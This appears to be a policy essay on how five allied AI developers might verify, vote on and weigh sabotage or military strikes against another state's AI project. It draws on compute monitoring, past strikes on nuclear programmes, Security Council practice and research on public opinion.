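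Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, located data centres holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for the largest sites. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. They conclude that as the computing power needed for a dangerous system falls, finding hidden data centres will be the first part of enforcement to become unworkable.

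Finding a data centre does not show what it is being used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the world has about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts. If an intelligence service wrongly suspected one harmless site in ten, it would have nearly 50 false suspects.

Inspectors with access could do better. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a power meter can reveal training hidden at a site that has declared it is answering users' requests. After a day, the best attempt at concealment went undetected in about one run in seven, and it needed 93 per cent more computing power to get the same result. That miss rate is slightly lower than the 20 per cent in the voting model, but it applies to a declared site with a meter installed, and the sixth state has not let anyone in.

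Without access, the five would depend on espionage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests looking for secret projects through intercepted messages, interviews with researchers, and financial records of hiring and chip rentals. It compares these methods to past searches for secret weapons programmes and cites the official British review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, which examined the failure over Iraq. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing power. If several members each developed their own, their votes would also become more independent.

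The commentary in AI Frontiers on MAIM's observability problem agrees that governments should track chips and data centres closely, but warns against relying on them too heavily. A country stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service might look as if it were racing toward superintelligence, while a better algorithm could produce a leap that no satellite would detect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model it had developed for considerably less money than leading American models. Work may also be spread over many laboratories, and a government that expects sabotage has a strong reason to release false information that understates its progress, which could mislead all five members at once.

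Suppose each member detects only 60 per cent of dangerous projects and raises false alarms about 20 per cent of harmless ones. Under a three-of-five rule, the alliance would attack 5.8 per cent of harmless projects and miss 32 per cent of dangerous ones. This would still be the best of the three main rules if a missed threat did between about 1.8 and 38 times as much harm as a false alarm. But if members initially put the chance of danger at 5 per cent, a three-to-two vote for action would raise it to only 26 per cent, compared with 57 per cent under the original error rates. Members might reasonably accept sanctions on the weaker evidence but refuse a strike.

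Even with better monitoring, governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

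Daley argues that solving one AI verification problem can worsen another. Closer inspection gives more assurance but also exposes secrets. Limiting what inspectors see protects those secrets but leaves more doubt, which opponents at home can use to demand still more inspection. He is discussing two powers that both want early warning of each other's progress, whereas the five want information about a project they may bomb, so the sixth state has even less reason to help. It may also be unable to prove its innocence. Before the 2003 war, Iraq could not fully document that it had destroyed its old weapons, and the United States treated the gaps as evidence that Iraq still had them.

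### How long real decisions have taken

The voting model does not include time, which is A's main worry. Past decisions suggest how long the five might need, although the time is measured from a different kind of event in each case.

| Body and rule | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization of American States, two thirds | Kennedy announces the quarantine of Cuba, 22 October 1962 | Vote to support it, 23 October | 1 day |
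| NATO, consensus | Attacks on the United States, 11 September 2001 | Provisional decision on collective defence, 12 September | 1 day |
| Security Council, nine votes and no veto | Iraq invades Kuwait, 2 August 1990 | Sanctions, 6 August | 4 days |
| Security Council, same rule | Iraq invades Kuwait, 2 August 1990 | Authorization of force, 29 November | 119 days |
| General Assembly, two thirds | Russian veto over Ukraine, 25 February 2022 | Demand for withdrawal, 2 March | 5 days |
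| US president, alone | Embassy bombings in East Africa, 7 August 1998 | Missile strikes, 20 August | 13 days |
| Security Council, sanctions return unless it votes otherwise | European notification about Iran, 28 August 2025 | Sanctions return, 27 September | 30 days |
| NATO, consensus | US request for planning to defend Turkey, January 2003 | Agreement, 16 February | about a month |
| Britain, consent under the Quebec Agreement | Warning that a decision is due, 30 April 1945 | Consent recorded, 4 July | 65 days |
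| Israel's government, alone | Photographs of Syria's reactor, March 2007 | Order to strike, 5 September | about 6 months |

The table leaves out the many cases where a body never reached a decision, so it makes groups look faster than they are. Even so, the number of governments explains little of the difference in speed. Twenty governments voted on Cuba in a day, while Israel alone took about six months to decide on Syria. The quickest decisions followed events that nobody could dispute, or approved a plan that was already prepared. The Security Council also took far longer to authorize a war over Kuwait than to impose sanctions.

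A's report is more like the Syrian photographs than an invasion. Checking it may take most of the time, and A would have to do that even if it needed nobody's permission. Acting quickly can also mean checking too little. One of the targets the United States struck in August 1998 was a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. The US government had linked the factory to chemical weapons largely through a soil sample, and investigators never confirmed the link.

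Delay can still change which rule is best. Suppose the outside project has a 5 per cent chance of finishing each day. If any one member could act after a day, the group would miss 5 per cent of dangerous projects, nearly all because it acted too late. If a vote needing three of five took a week, the group would miss 34 per cent. The majority rule would then be better only if a missed threat were less than about 26 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 132 times without delay. If the vote took one day, the group would miss only 11 per cent, and the threshold would be above 130 again. The need for speed is therefore at least as good a reason to prepare for a fast vote as to do without one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets no deadline for its Council's decision, where one would help most.

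### Why a lag is not warning time

The gap between rival developers can make delay seem less serious. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Most of the decisions in the table took less than seven months.

But that figure measures how long one country's models took to match another's. Warning time runs from when A learns that a project is close to becoming dangerous until the members can no longer stop it. Comparing released models reveals little about systems that a company has not released. If the outside project is in the lead, the lag measures how far behind the five are and gives them no warning. A follower can also close the gap at once by stealing a finished model.

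Past lags may be a poor guide to future ones if AI systems take over much of the research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on an expert workshop held in July 2025, calls increasingly automated AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise, though the experts disagreed about how likely that was. A project might stay seven months behind for years and then catch up within weeks, giving its rivals very little warning.

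Detection also uses up time. Suppose the outside project's training run lasts ten weeks. A notices it after five weeks and spends two more checking the informant's story, which leaves the three weeks that A reported to its partners. Even if the joint project had been seven months ahead throughout, the members would still have only those three weeks to vote and act.

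## What sabotage and strikes have achieved

Three weeks may be long enough for the five to vote and bomb a data centre. Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on how long the outside project would take to recover and what the five could do in that time. If an attack gains almost nothing, it hardly matters who may approve it. Nobody is known to have bombed an AI project to stop it, so most of the evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes, and experts still disagree about the most famous of those.

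### Did bombing Osirak delay Iraq?

In 2002 Ehud Barak, the former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the 1981 raid on the Osiraq reactor had set Iraq back by as much as 15 years. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, argues that it caused no substantial delay. The length of the delay depends partly on how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Israel estimated about 8 kilograms a year, France 4, Iraq 2 and the CIA 1. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. So Israel feared that Iraq could make a bomb every year, while the CIA's figure implied one every five years at best.

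Iraq would also have had to do this unnoticed. By Reiter's account, diverting enough plutonium for one weapon meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, in front of French technicians who filed daily reports. The diversion would also have required extra fuel, which France could have stopped supplying.

After the raid, Saddam Hussein released his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and told him to build a bomb in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins, and learned from the KGB how to disguise its new sites. Some of the testimony is shaky, because several people who knew the programme accuse one of Reiter's Iraqi witnesses, Khidhir Hamza,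 of lying or exaggerating.

Jeremy Tamsett makes the best defence of the raid that Reiter considers. He argued that it forced Iraq to give up plutonium and enrich uranium instead, which proved too difficult to finish by 1991. Reiter answers that in 1990 Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Reiter adds that Iraq could not have had a working weapon by 1991 in any case, because its scientists had not finished designing one.

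Richard Betts, an American political scientist, went further in *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006). He saw no evidence that the raid had slowed Iraq's progress towards a bomb and thought the raid might have sped it up. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer tested such claims against new Iraqi sources, some of which became available only after the 2003 invasion. She concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical path. Ten years after the attack, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

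Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about what Israel interrupted. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb, but his source is Hamza. On Braut-Hegghammer's account, the Iraqi effort was drifting, and the reactor was meant to provide know-how for a possible later programme. Her version is worse for Israel because it means the raid gave Saddam a goal he had not yet committed to.

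Iraq's nuclear weapons program was stopped only by the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, argues that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor delayed Saddam just long enough that he still had no bomb when the war began. Pollack may be right, but nobody in 1981 could have counted on Iraq invading Kuwait.

### Sixteen attacks

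Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, looked beyond Osirak at 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 to see whether each had delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. Peacetime raids caused modest delays. Raids during wars between states were less effective, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. In 1991, for example, some Iraqi facilities escaped American bombing partly because the United States did not know they existed or could not locate them.

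The attacks that worked came well before the target was close to a bomb. Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that this is also when attacks are hardest to justify under international law. A, by contrast, has a slightly stronger claim of imminent danger than Israel had in 1981, but would probably gain less from an attack.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, built a second dataset to find out when states attack nuclear programmes. It covers 1941 to 2000 and includes attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out, such as India's plans in the 1980s to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. The programmes most at risk belonged to highly authoritarian states that had already fought the potential attacker. Fear of retaliation or condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. Fox and colleagues (2020) reran the analysis from the 2010 journal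 version with the same data and code, and got the same estimate for the effect of past conflict. They did not test whether the result held under different assumptions.

The finding on retaliation is evidence against the idea that fear will restrain B, but the dataset covers only targets without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann also writes, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, that the United States left Chinese and North Korean facilities alone partly because it expected the military consequences of attacking them to be too severe.

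The five cannot predict from these datasets what their own strike would achieve, because governments choose their targets. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one main facility, so a single raid could disable the programme. Results from such targets probably overstate what a strike would do to a programme spread over many sites. The results may also be biased the other way, because governments attack the programmes they fear most, and the leaders of those programmes may be the most determined to start again. The datasets omit undetected sabotage and governments that gave up early for fear of being bombed. Syria never rebuilt its reactor, but it was also fighting a civil war from 2011, and sixteen cases are too few to separate the effect of a strike from other causes.

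### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, broke centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 of some 9,000 machines. Iran replaced them within months and produced more low-enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated the sabotage had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, though some outside experts doubted it. The officials could still be right, since Iran might have expanded enrichment much faster without the sabotage.

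Stuxnet did not start a war, but many analysts saw cyberattacks in 2012 as partly retaliation for it. Hackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and others disrupted the websites of American banks. Saudi Arabia had no known role in Stuxnet, so D has reason to worry about retaliation for covert operations as well as for bombing.

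### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. President Trump said the attacks had "completely and fully obliterated" the programme. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in an early report that they had set it back by only a few months, according to Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) of the Associated Press. A week later the Pentagon said the setback was probably closer to two years.

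The two countries went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. In May, Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* relayed a Reuters report that American intelligence still thought Iran would need about a year to build a weapon, the same estimate as the previous summer. One reason may be that the United States had largely avoided nuclear targets in the new war, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026).

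That year is the time Iran would need to build a bomb if it decided to. The delay is the difference between that year and the time Iran would have needed before the attacks, estimates of which had ranged from months to about three years. So even after watching Iran closely for two decades, American agencies could not say with much confidence how much the bombing had delayed it.

The physical damage seems to have lasted. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, a Saudi-owned newspaper. But Iran may still have the material it had already enriched. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites experts who thought it might be enough for up to ten bombs after further processing.

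Nobody outside Iran can check what the strikes there achieved. IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. By November 2026 they could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that they had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility.

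Bombing a nuclear program can leave inspectors knowing less about it. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, writes that inspectors have never seen the plant and still do not know exactly where it is. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly cautions that a failure to verify is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. Without verification, however, the next decision on whether to bomb will rest on weaker evidence. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes new alarm about another site, Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike.

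Iran accuses its attackers of using the legal authority of IAEA inspectors as cover for military strikes. IAEA findings critical of Iran did precede the attacks in 2025 and 2026, though that does not show that the agency meant to help the attackers.

In June 2025 Iran retaliated with missiles that killed about 30 people in Israel, and it fired others at an American air base in Qatar. In 2026 its retaliation extended to data centres.

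### Data centres as targets

Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf the day after the second war began. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that Iran targeted two in the United Arab Emirates, that debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, and that the attacks caused regional outages. About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as possible targets. It then threatened a $30 billion AI data centre in the Emirates but did not carry out the threat.

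The episode is direct evidence that cheap weapons can interrupt computing at a large commercial site. It does not show how long bombing would stop an AI project, since Amazon's sites served many customers and Iran was not trying to stop a particular training run. It also shows that retaliation may fall on countries other than those that started the fighting. The United States and Israel had started the war, but the damaged buildings were in the Emirates and Bahrain.

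In some ways a large AI data centre is a better target than a reactor. Project Rainier, the Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, so it would be very hard to hide. Its work would also be hard to move, because the densest racks of AI chips need liquid cooling and older data centres would have to be rebuilt to run them. If the outside project depends on one such site, it has a single weak point, as Iraq did in 1981.

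But a developer can protect its results far more easily than Iraq could. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that determine what it does, and anyone with access can copy them. The published weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A copy saved for resuming training is several times larger but still easy to store elsewhere. Unlike Iran, which had one stock of uranium to hide, the sixth state could keep the same model in ten places. Its engineers would also still know how they had built the model.

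Some organisations do not back up their data. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre shut down more than 600 public services and destroyed about 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no backup. A developer that expected an attack would presumably be more careful to keep copies.

### How much delay a strike might buy

A rough calculation shows how much depends on these details. Let w be the weeks of computing still to do at full capacity, f the share of that capacity the project can still use after the strike, and s the weeks it needs to restart. The work that remains now takes w/f weeks, so:

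delay = w/f − w + s

Suppose the whole training run takes ten weeks and restarting takes four. Then w is 10 if the strike comes before training begins, and 3 if it comes when A reports that three weeks remain. If the later strike also destroys every saved copy, the project has to repeat all ten weeks of work, and the delay is 10/f − 3 + s.

| Computing power left after the strike | Strike before training starts | Strike with three weeks left | Strike with three weeks left, all copies destroyed |
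|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 14 weeks | 7 weeks | 21 weeks |
| A quarter | 34 weeks | 13 weeks | 41 weeks |
| A tenth | 94 weeks | 31 weeks | 101 weeks |

The inputs are invented, and the longest delays are probably too long, because a rich state would buy or rent more machines within two years. But a late strike clearly causes much less delay than an early one if the copies survive, which fits what Kreps and Fuhrmann found for nuclear programmes. If training has finished and a copy is safe, a strike cannot delay the model, but it can still reduce how many copies the developer can run, and so slow any research the model does.

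The sixth state might also respond by trying harder. In the policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that an attack may persuade a country at an early stage that a bomb is too expensive, but a country that has mastered the technology may speed up. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis based on few cases. If it holds for AI, a project three weeks from finishing is the kind most likely to speed up.

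### Whose services would stop

The harm to civilians depends on what else the data centre does. A site used only for training could shut down without many people noticing. A shared one might also hold a bank's accounts or a hospital's records, and an attacker may not know whose data is inside. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, argue that governments' peacetime decisions about where data centres go and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians in wartime. This applies to the five as well, because if they rent computing power in buildings that also serve hospitals, retaliation could shut down the hospitals' systems.

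Mistaken strikes would probably hurt civilians more than justified ones, because a data centre that turns out to be harmless is more likely to be an ordinary commercial site with thousands of customers.

### What this does to the voting rule

In the earlier comparison of voting rules, R stood for the loss from a missed threat relative to the loss from a false alarm. Suppose any attack causes a loss of 1, whether or not the project is dangerous. A dangerous project left alone would cause a loss of M, and an attack has a probability p of preventing that loss. The group's expected loss from leaving a dangerous project alone is then pM − 1 greater than from attacking it, so R = pM − 1.

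This example uses an M of 60 and the first set of error rates. If attacks always work, R is 59, and requiring two of the five votes gives the lowest expected loss. If they work one time in four, R is 14 and three votes are best. If they work one time in forty, R is 0.5 and four are best. If they work less than one time in sixty, the group does better not to attack. So the less members trust an attack to work, the more votes they should require.

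Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might put M at 10,000. Even if p is only one in four, R is about 2,500, so the poor record of past attacks does little to change such a person's mind. The possibility of backfiring should matter more to them, because if an attack makes disaster more likely, p is negative and a larger M makes attacking worse. People with the greatest fears about AI should therefore care more about whether the Osirak raid strengthened Saddam's determination than about how many years it delayed his nuclear program.

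Covert sabotage may do far less harm than bombing. If it does a tenth as much harm, M rises from 60 to 600, and even a one-in-twenty chance of success gives an R of 29, just enough for a two-vote rule. This favours letting a small committee approve sabotage, provided that the sabotage stays limited and its discovery would not bring retaliation on the scale that bombing would.

For a strike, p depends mostly on what the five do with the time they gain. A thirteen-week delay prevents nothing if the project then finishes anyway. Braut-Hegghammer argues that attacks may be counterproductive unless the attackers also address the target's own security concerns. Here that could mean offering trade and a share in the joint project's benefits to the sixth state if it accepts inspections. D does the most business there, so much of the offer would have to come from D. If the others bomb the data centre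 over D's objection, D may refuse to help with the negotiations, and a strike so late in training is worth little without negotiations.

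## What collective approval changes

The strike does the same damage and delays the outside project by the same number of weeks whether D votes for or against it. The vote could still matter if it changes whether D helps with the negotiations afterwards, whether voters tolerate the consequences, or whether the sixth state retaliates. Most research on these questions concerns open wars and the UN Security Council, and scholars disagree about why the Council's approval should matter.

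### Approval as information

Thompson, in *Coercion Through IOs* (international organizations), asks why the United States goes to the UN Security Council for operations it could carry out alone. He thinks it wants to reassure two audiences. Foreign leaders know a good deal about the target but are unsure what the attacker wants. Going to the Council reassures them because it brings delay, scrutiny and limits on the attacker's aims, which a government with hidden ambitions would be less willing to accept. Foreign voters know much less, so they use the Council's decision as a shortcut for judging whether an attack is justified. In January 2003, two thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons.

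Working through the UN Security Council limited what the United States and Britain could do after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Their warships let vessels through the embargo for weeks while diplomats sought the Council's permission to stop them. To get a resolution authorizing war, the United States had to accept a deadline of 15 January, later than it wanted. President George H. W. Bush wrote afterwards that occupying Iraq would have gone far beyond what the resolutions allowed, though he had other reasons to stop.

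An endorsement is informative only if the endorser might have refused. Thompson therefore expects little from a coalition of like-minded states, and the American political scientist Terrence Chapman has argued that voters learn more from the support of a body that is usually reluctant to back force. This is a problem for the five, who are all building powerful AI and would all gain if a competitor failed. Outsiders would learn little from A's vote or B's, but more from D's, because D has the most to lose. A majority that overrides D therefore gives up its most persuasive supporter. D's vote would also be less persuasive if the others paid for it.

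On this theory, a fast vote also reassures other governments less. Going to the Council reassures them partly because it takes time and gives them a chance to change the plan. If the five approve a strike within an hour, they have shown very little restraint.

### Approval as a bargain

Voeten (2005) argues in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* that governments and citizens generally want political reassurance from the Council about the consequences of using force, rather than an independent judgement. On his account, a Council decision shows whether the major powers think an attack crosses a limit they should defend together, and approval means that the states best able to resist the attack have agreed not to resist it.

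The diplomacy of November 1990 fits a bargain better than a request for expert opinion, which payments and threats would discredit. The US Secretary of State, James Baker, spent much of the month offering concessions and side-payments for votes. The resolution passed by twelve votes to two, with China abstaining, and the United States then cut off about $70 million in aid to Yemen, which had voted against it.

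The two theories imply that different votes matter most. If approval works as information, D's vote matters most. If it works as a bargain, the votes that matter are those of powers that could retaliate or help the sixth state retaliate, and these powers may not be members of the joint project. E's vote would then add little, while a private assurance from the sixth state's nuclear-armed friend could matter more than the votes of all five members.

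A third possibility is that people think an approved attack is more legitimate. Thompson doubts this. In 325 pages of Council debates on Iraq, he found only one speaker who used "legitimate" or "legitimacy" to describe the Council or its resolutions approvingly. But many delegates spoke of the will of the international community, and a voter could easily take that to mean legitimacy.

### The coalitions against Iraq

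The UN Security Council gave a clear mandate for the US-led war against Iraq in 1991, but not for the one in 2003. The United States and Britain claimed that earlier resolutions still authorized force, but most other Council members disagreed.

| | 1991 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Authorized force in November 1990 | Sponsors dropped a draft resolution they could not pass |
| Troops | Almost forty countries sent military or medical personnel | The United States and Britain sent nearly all the invading troops, with about 2,000 from Australia and 200 from Poland |
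| Money | Other governments gave about $54 billion | The United States paid nearly all of its own costs |
| Bases | Saudi Arabia hosted the main force, and Turkey let aircraft attack from its territory | Kuwait hosted the main force, Saudi Arabia quietly allowed use of an air command centre, and Turkey refused to let ground troops through |

The White House listed 49 members of its coalition in 2003, but some of them, such as Iceland and Palau, had no armed forces.

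A mandate does not explain the whole difference. In 1990 Iraq had just annexed Kuwait, whereas in 2003 it had not recently attacked another country. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates gave about $37 billion of the $54 billion and had urgent reasons of their own to pay. The mandate probably mattered more for the $10 billion from Japan and $6.5 billion from Germany, whose governments faced constitutional obstacles to supporting a war and presented this one as a UN effort.

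Thompson's better evidence is what governments asked for at the time. By November 1990 every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except Britain had made Council approval a condition of supporting an attack. President François Mitterrand of France thought the right of self-defence was a sufficient legal basis, but told Baker that "Fifty-five million French people are not international lawyers". Some of these governments might have joined anyway, but they plainly expected a resolution to help them at home.

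Turkey's refusal to host American ground troops in 2003 is the clearest case where collective approval might have changed a military plan. A Turkish diplomat told Thompson that a Security Council resolution would have shifted opinion enough to allow more active support, such as a base for those troops. The motion in parliament failed by only three votes, so even a small shift could have been enough. Approval might also sway C's legislators, though they may care more about the Security Council's approval than about a vote among five AI developers.

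Late approval seems to be worth less. In July 2003 India declined to send troops to occupied Iraq without an explicit UN mandate. The Security Council authorized a multinational force that October, but India still sent no troops. By then the occupation was also more dangerous, so the delay may not have been the only reason.

Germany opposed the invasion but let American forces keep using their bases on its soil. C might similarly honour an old basing agreement after voting against a strike.

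### What voters abroad and at home think

Thompson compares European opinion before the two wars. About 70 per cent of Western Europeans supported intervention in the first, but in January 2003 only 19 per cent of Europeans supported it in the second. The Council's mandate to attack cannot explain the 70 per cent figure, because that poll dates from October 1990, more than a month before the Council authorized the war. The Council's earlier involvement may have raised support, since it had already imposed sanctions and let navies enforce them.

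Polls that asked about the same war with and without approval are more useful. In January 2003, EOS Gallup Europe asked people in thirty European countries whether the United States should attack Iraq without UN approval. Slovakia was the only country where more people said yes than no. When the poll asked whether their own country should take part if the Security Council approved, more people said yes than no in fifteen countries. The Council never approved the war, so the second question remained hypothetical. The questions also differed in whose action they asked about, since the first concerned an American attack and the second concerned the respondent's own country.

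Approval also seems to win support more readily than contributions. On the eve of the 1991 Gulf War, most French people supported the use of force, but 57 per cent opposed French military involvement. In Italy, three fifths favoured force, but only a third wanted to send Italian combat troops. If the same holds for the five, a unanimous vote might win B sympathy among C's voters without making them more willing to lend the runway.

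Experiments can separate the effect of approval from other differences between wars because researchers randomly assign who reads about it. *An ‘A’ for Effort* (Tago and Ikeda, 2013) reports a survey experiment in Japan on how the Security Council's involvement affects foreign support for American military action. In *Ignore the vetoes and forget about coalitions of the willing*, Tago (2015) advises the United States not to be deterred by a likely veto, and not to rely on a coalition of friends as a substitute for the Council. If he is right, A could gain from asking the Council even if A expected to fail, though the debate would warn the outside project.

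American voters are a harder test, since many rally behind a president whatever other countries think. Thompson considers the effect of endorsements on American opinion mixed. Chapman and his colleague Dan Reiter found in 2004 that a president's approval rating rose by up to nine percentage points more during a military crisis when the Council supported the United States. But presidents may seek the Council's support mainly for popular operations, which would exaggerate the effect. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (2011), Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues combined survey data with an experiment on a hypothetical American intervention in East Timor, and found that endorsement mattered most to people who lacked confidence in the president and valued the institution giving it. The other members' approval might therefore help A's leader most among citizens who distrust the leader but respect the joint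 project.

Public support can affect whether leaders use force. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes experiments on members of Israel's parliament, who were more willing to use force when the public favoured it because they feared the political consequences of defying voters. So if approval by the five makes a strike more popular, it may also make one more likely, even against a harmless project. Sarah Maxey, an American scholar of international relations, argues that brief surges of support at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq allowed institutional changes that were hard to reverse. A strike committee that the five created during one alarm could similarly outlast the support for it.

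### Opinion on attacking AI projects

No representative survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether people would support sabotaging or bombing a foreign AI project, or whether allied approval would change their minds. In the nearest large poll, Gallup found that 39 per cent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons, rising to 53 per cent if another country was developing them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Fear of a rival clearly affects opinion, but people who want to match a rival may not want to attack it.

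Two small experiments did ask about a strike. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a pilot with 42 people recruited through LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a common subject. About half imagined being the US president and learning that a Chinese AI system had begun rapidly improving itself. In this scenario, every adviser recommended a strike, and 38 per cent of the participants given it (about eight people) authorized one.

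*Mikko's Shortform* describes a study that gave 40 people in the United States a similar scenario. In it, 90 per cent of conservatives and 20 per cent of liberals authorized the strike. The samples are far too small to estimate national opinion, and neither experiment varied whether allies approved. A larger experiment could tell some respondents that all five members had voted for a strike and others that D had voted against it.

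### Would the sixth state retaliate less?

A government under attack has less reason than a foreign voter to care who approved the attack. The best evidence comes from sanctions. In *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, Mertens studied sanctions that began between 1945 and 2005. He counted a target as retaliating if it imposed sanctions on the sender within a year. On average, support from an international organization lowered the estimated chance of retaliation by about 3.8 percentage points.

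The average combines very different results for weak and strong senders. When the sender's economy was less than a third the size of the target's, the chance of retaliation was 12.2 per cent without an organization's support and 1.7 per cent with it. When the sender's economy was more than a hundred times larger, the chance was about 1 per cent either way. Mertens suggests that an organization's support shows the target that more countries might join in and makes retaliation look less justified. In 2015, for example, the World Trade Organization authorized Canada and Mexico to impose over $1 billion in trade sanctions on the United States. The United States did not retaliate, despite its far larger economy.

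In an earlier example, D lost 20 when it faced retaliation for sanctions. Lowering the chance of retaliation by 3.8 percentage points would be worth 0.76 to D, and the larger reduction for weak senders would be worth 2.1. Either reduction would help D, but not enough to replace a promise of compensation.

Organizations may prefer to support sanctions that were unlikely to provoke retaliation anyway. Mertens tries to correct for this, and the results mostly hold. A further test compared the same pairs of countries over time. The benefit for weaker senders remained, but the average effect was no longer statistically significant in the fuller versions of the test. The main estimates also rest on only 73 cases of retaliation, and they count only sanctions as retaliation, so a target that responded with a cyberattack would count as not having retaliated.

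A vote among the five might not count as an organization's support. In his main analysis, Mertens treats the European Union as a sender of sanctions, so he counts its sanctions as supported only if another organization backs them. By that standard, the five would need an endorsement from outside the joint project. However, his results also held when he counted the Union's own approval as support.

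There is no comparable study of bombing, and the known cases give little reason to expect that a mandate would protect anyone from retaliation. In 1991 the Security Council had explicitly authorized the coalition against Iraq, but Iraq still fired dozens of missiles at Saudi Arabia and at Israel, which was not taking part in the fighting. Iraq did not retaliate in the same way for the Osirak raid, which the Council condemned, but it was already at war with Iran at the time. Retaliation may depend much more on what the target can reach and whom else it is fighting than on how the attackers voted.

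A public vote could discourage retaliation by persuading the sixth state that all five would fight back, or encourage it by giving that state a list of governments to punish. NATO's consensus over Kosovo did not test this, since Yugoslavia could hardly retaliate against most of the members.

### Operations that nobody announces

Approval of covert sabotage cannot reassure voters or foreign governments who never hear about it. It can still give C and D less reason to break with B, since they accepted the operation beforehand. But the surveys and the wars against Iraq offer little evidence about this effect, because they concern attacks that everyone could see.

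Other governments react to attacks they learn about. A senior White House official told Thompson that the 1998 American missile strike on a factory in Sudan "aggravated bilateral relationships all over the place". The five could try to limit such anger by keeping each operation secret but publishing the rule under which their committee may approve sabotage. Outsiders would know the rule, but not whether a particular operation had followed it.

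The members could also keep a sealed record of each vote and release it if the sixth state discovered the sabotage. That might help B show that it had not acted recklessly, but it would confirm that its partners were involved. Publishing the five votes would also make it harder for the sixth state's leaders to avoid retaliating, whereas Israel's silence in 2007 helped President Assad hold back.
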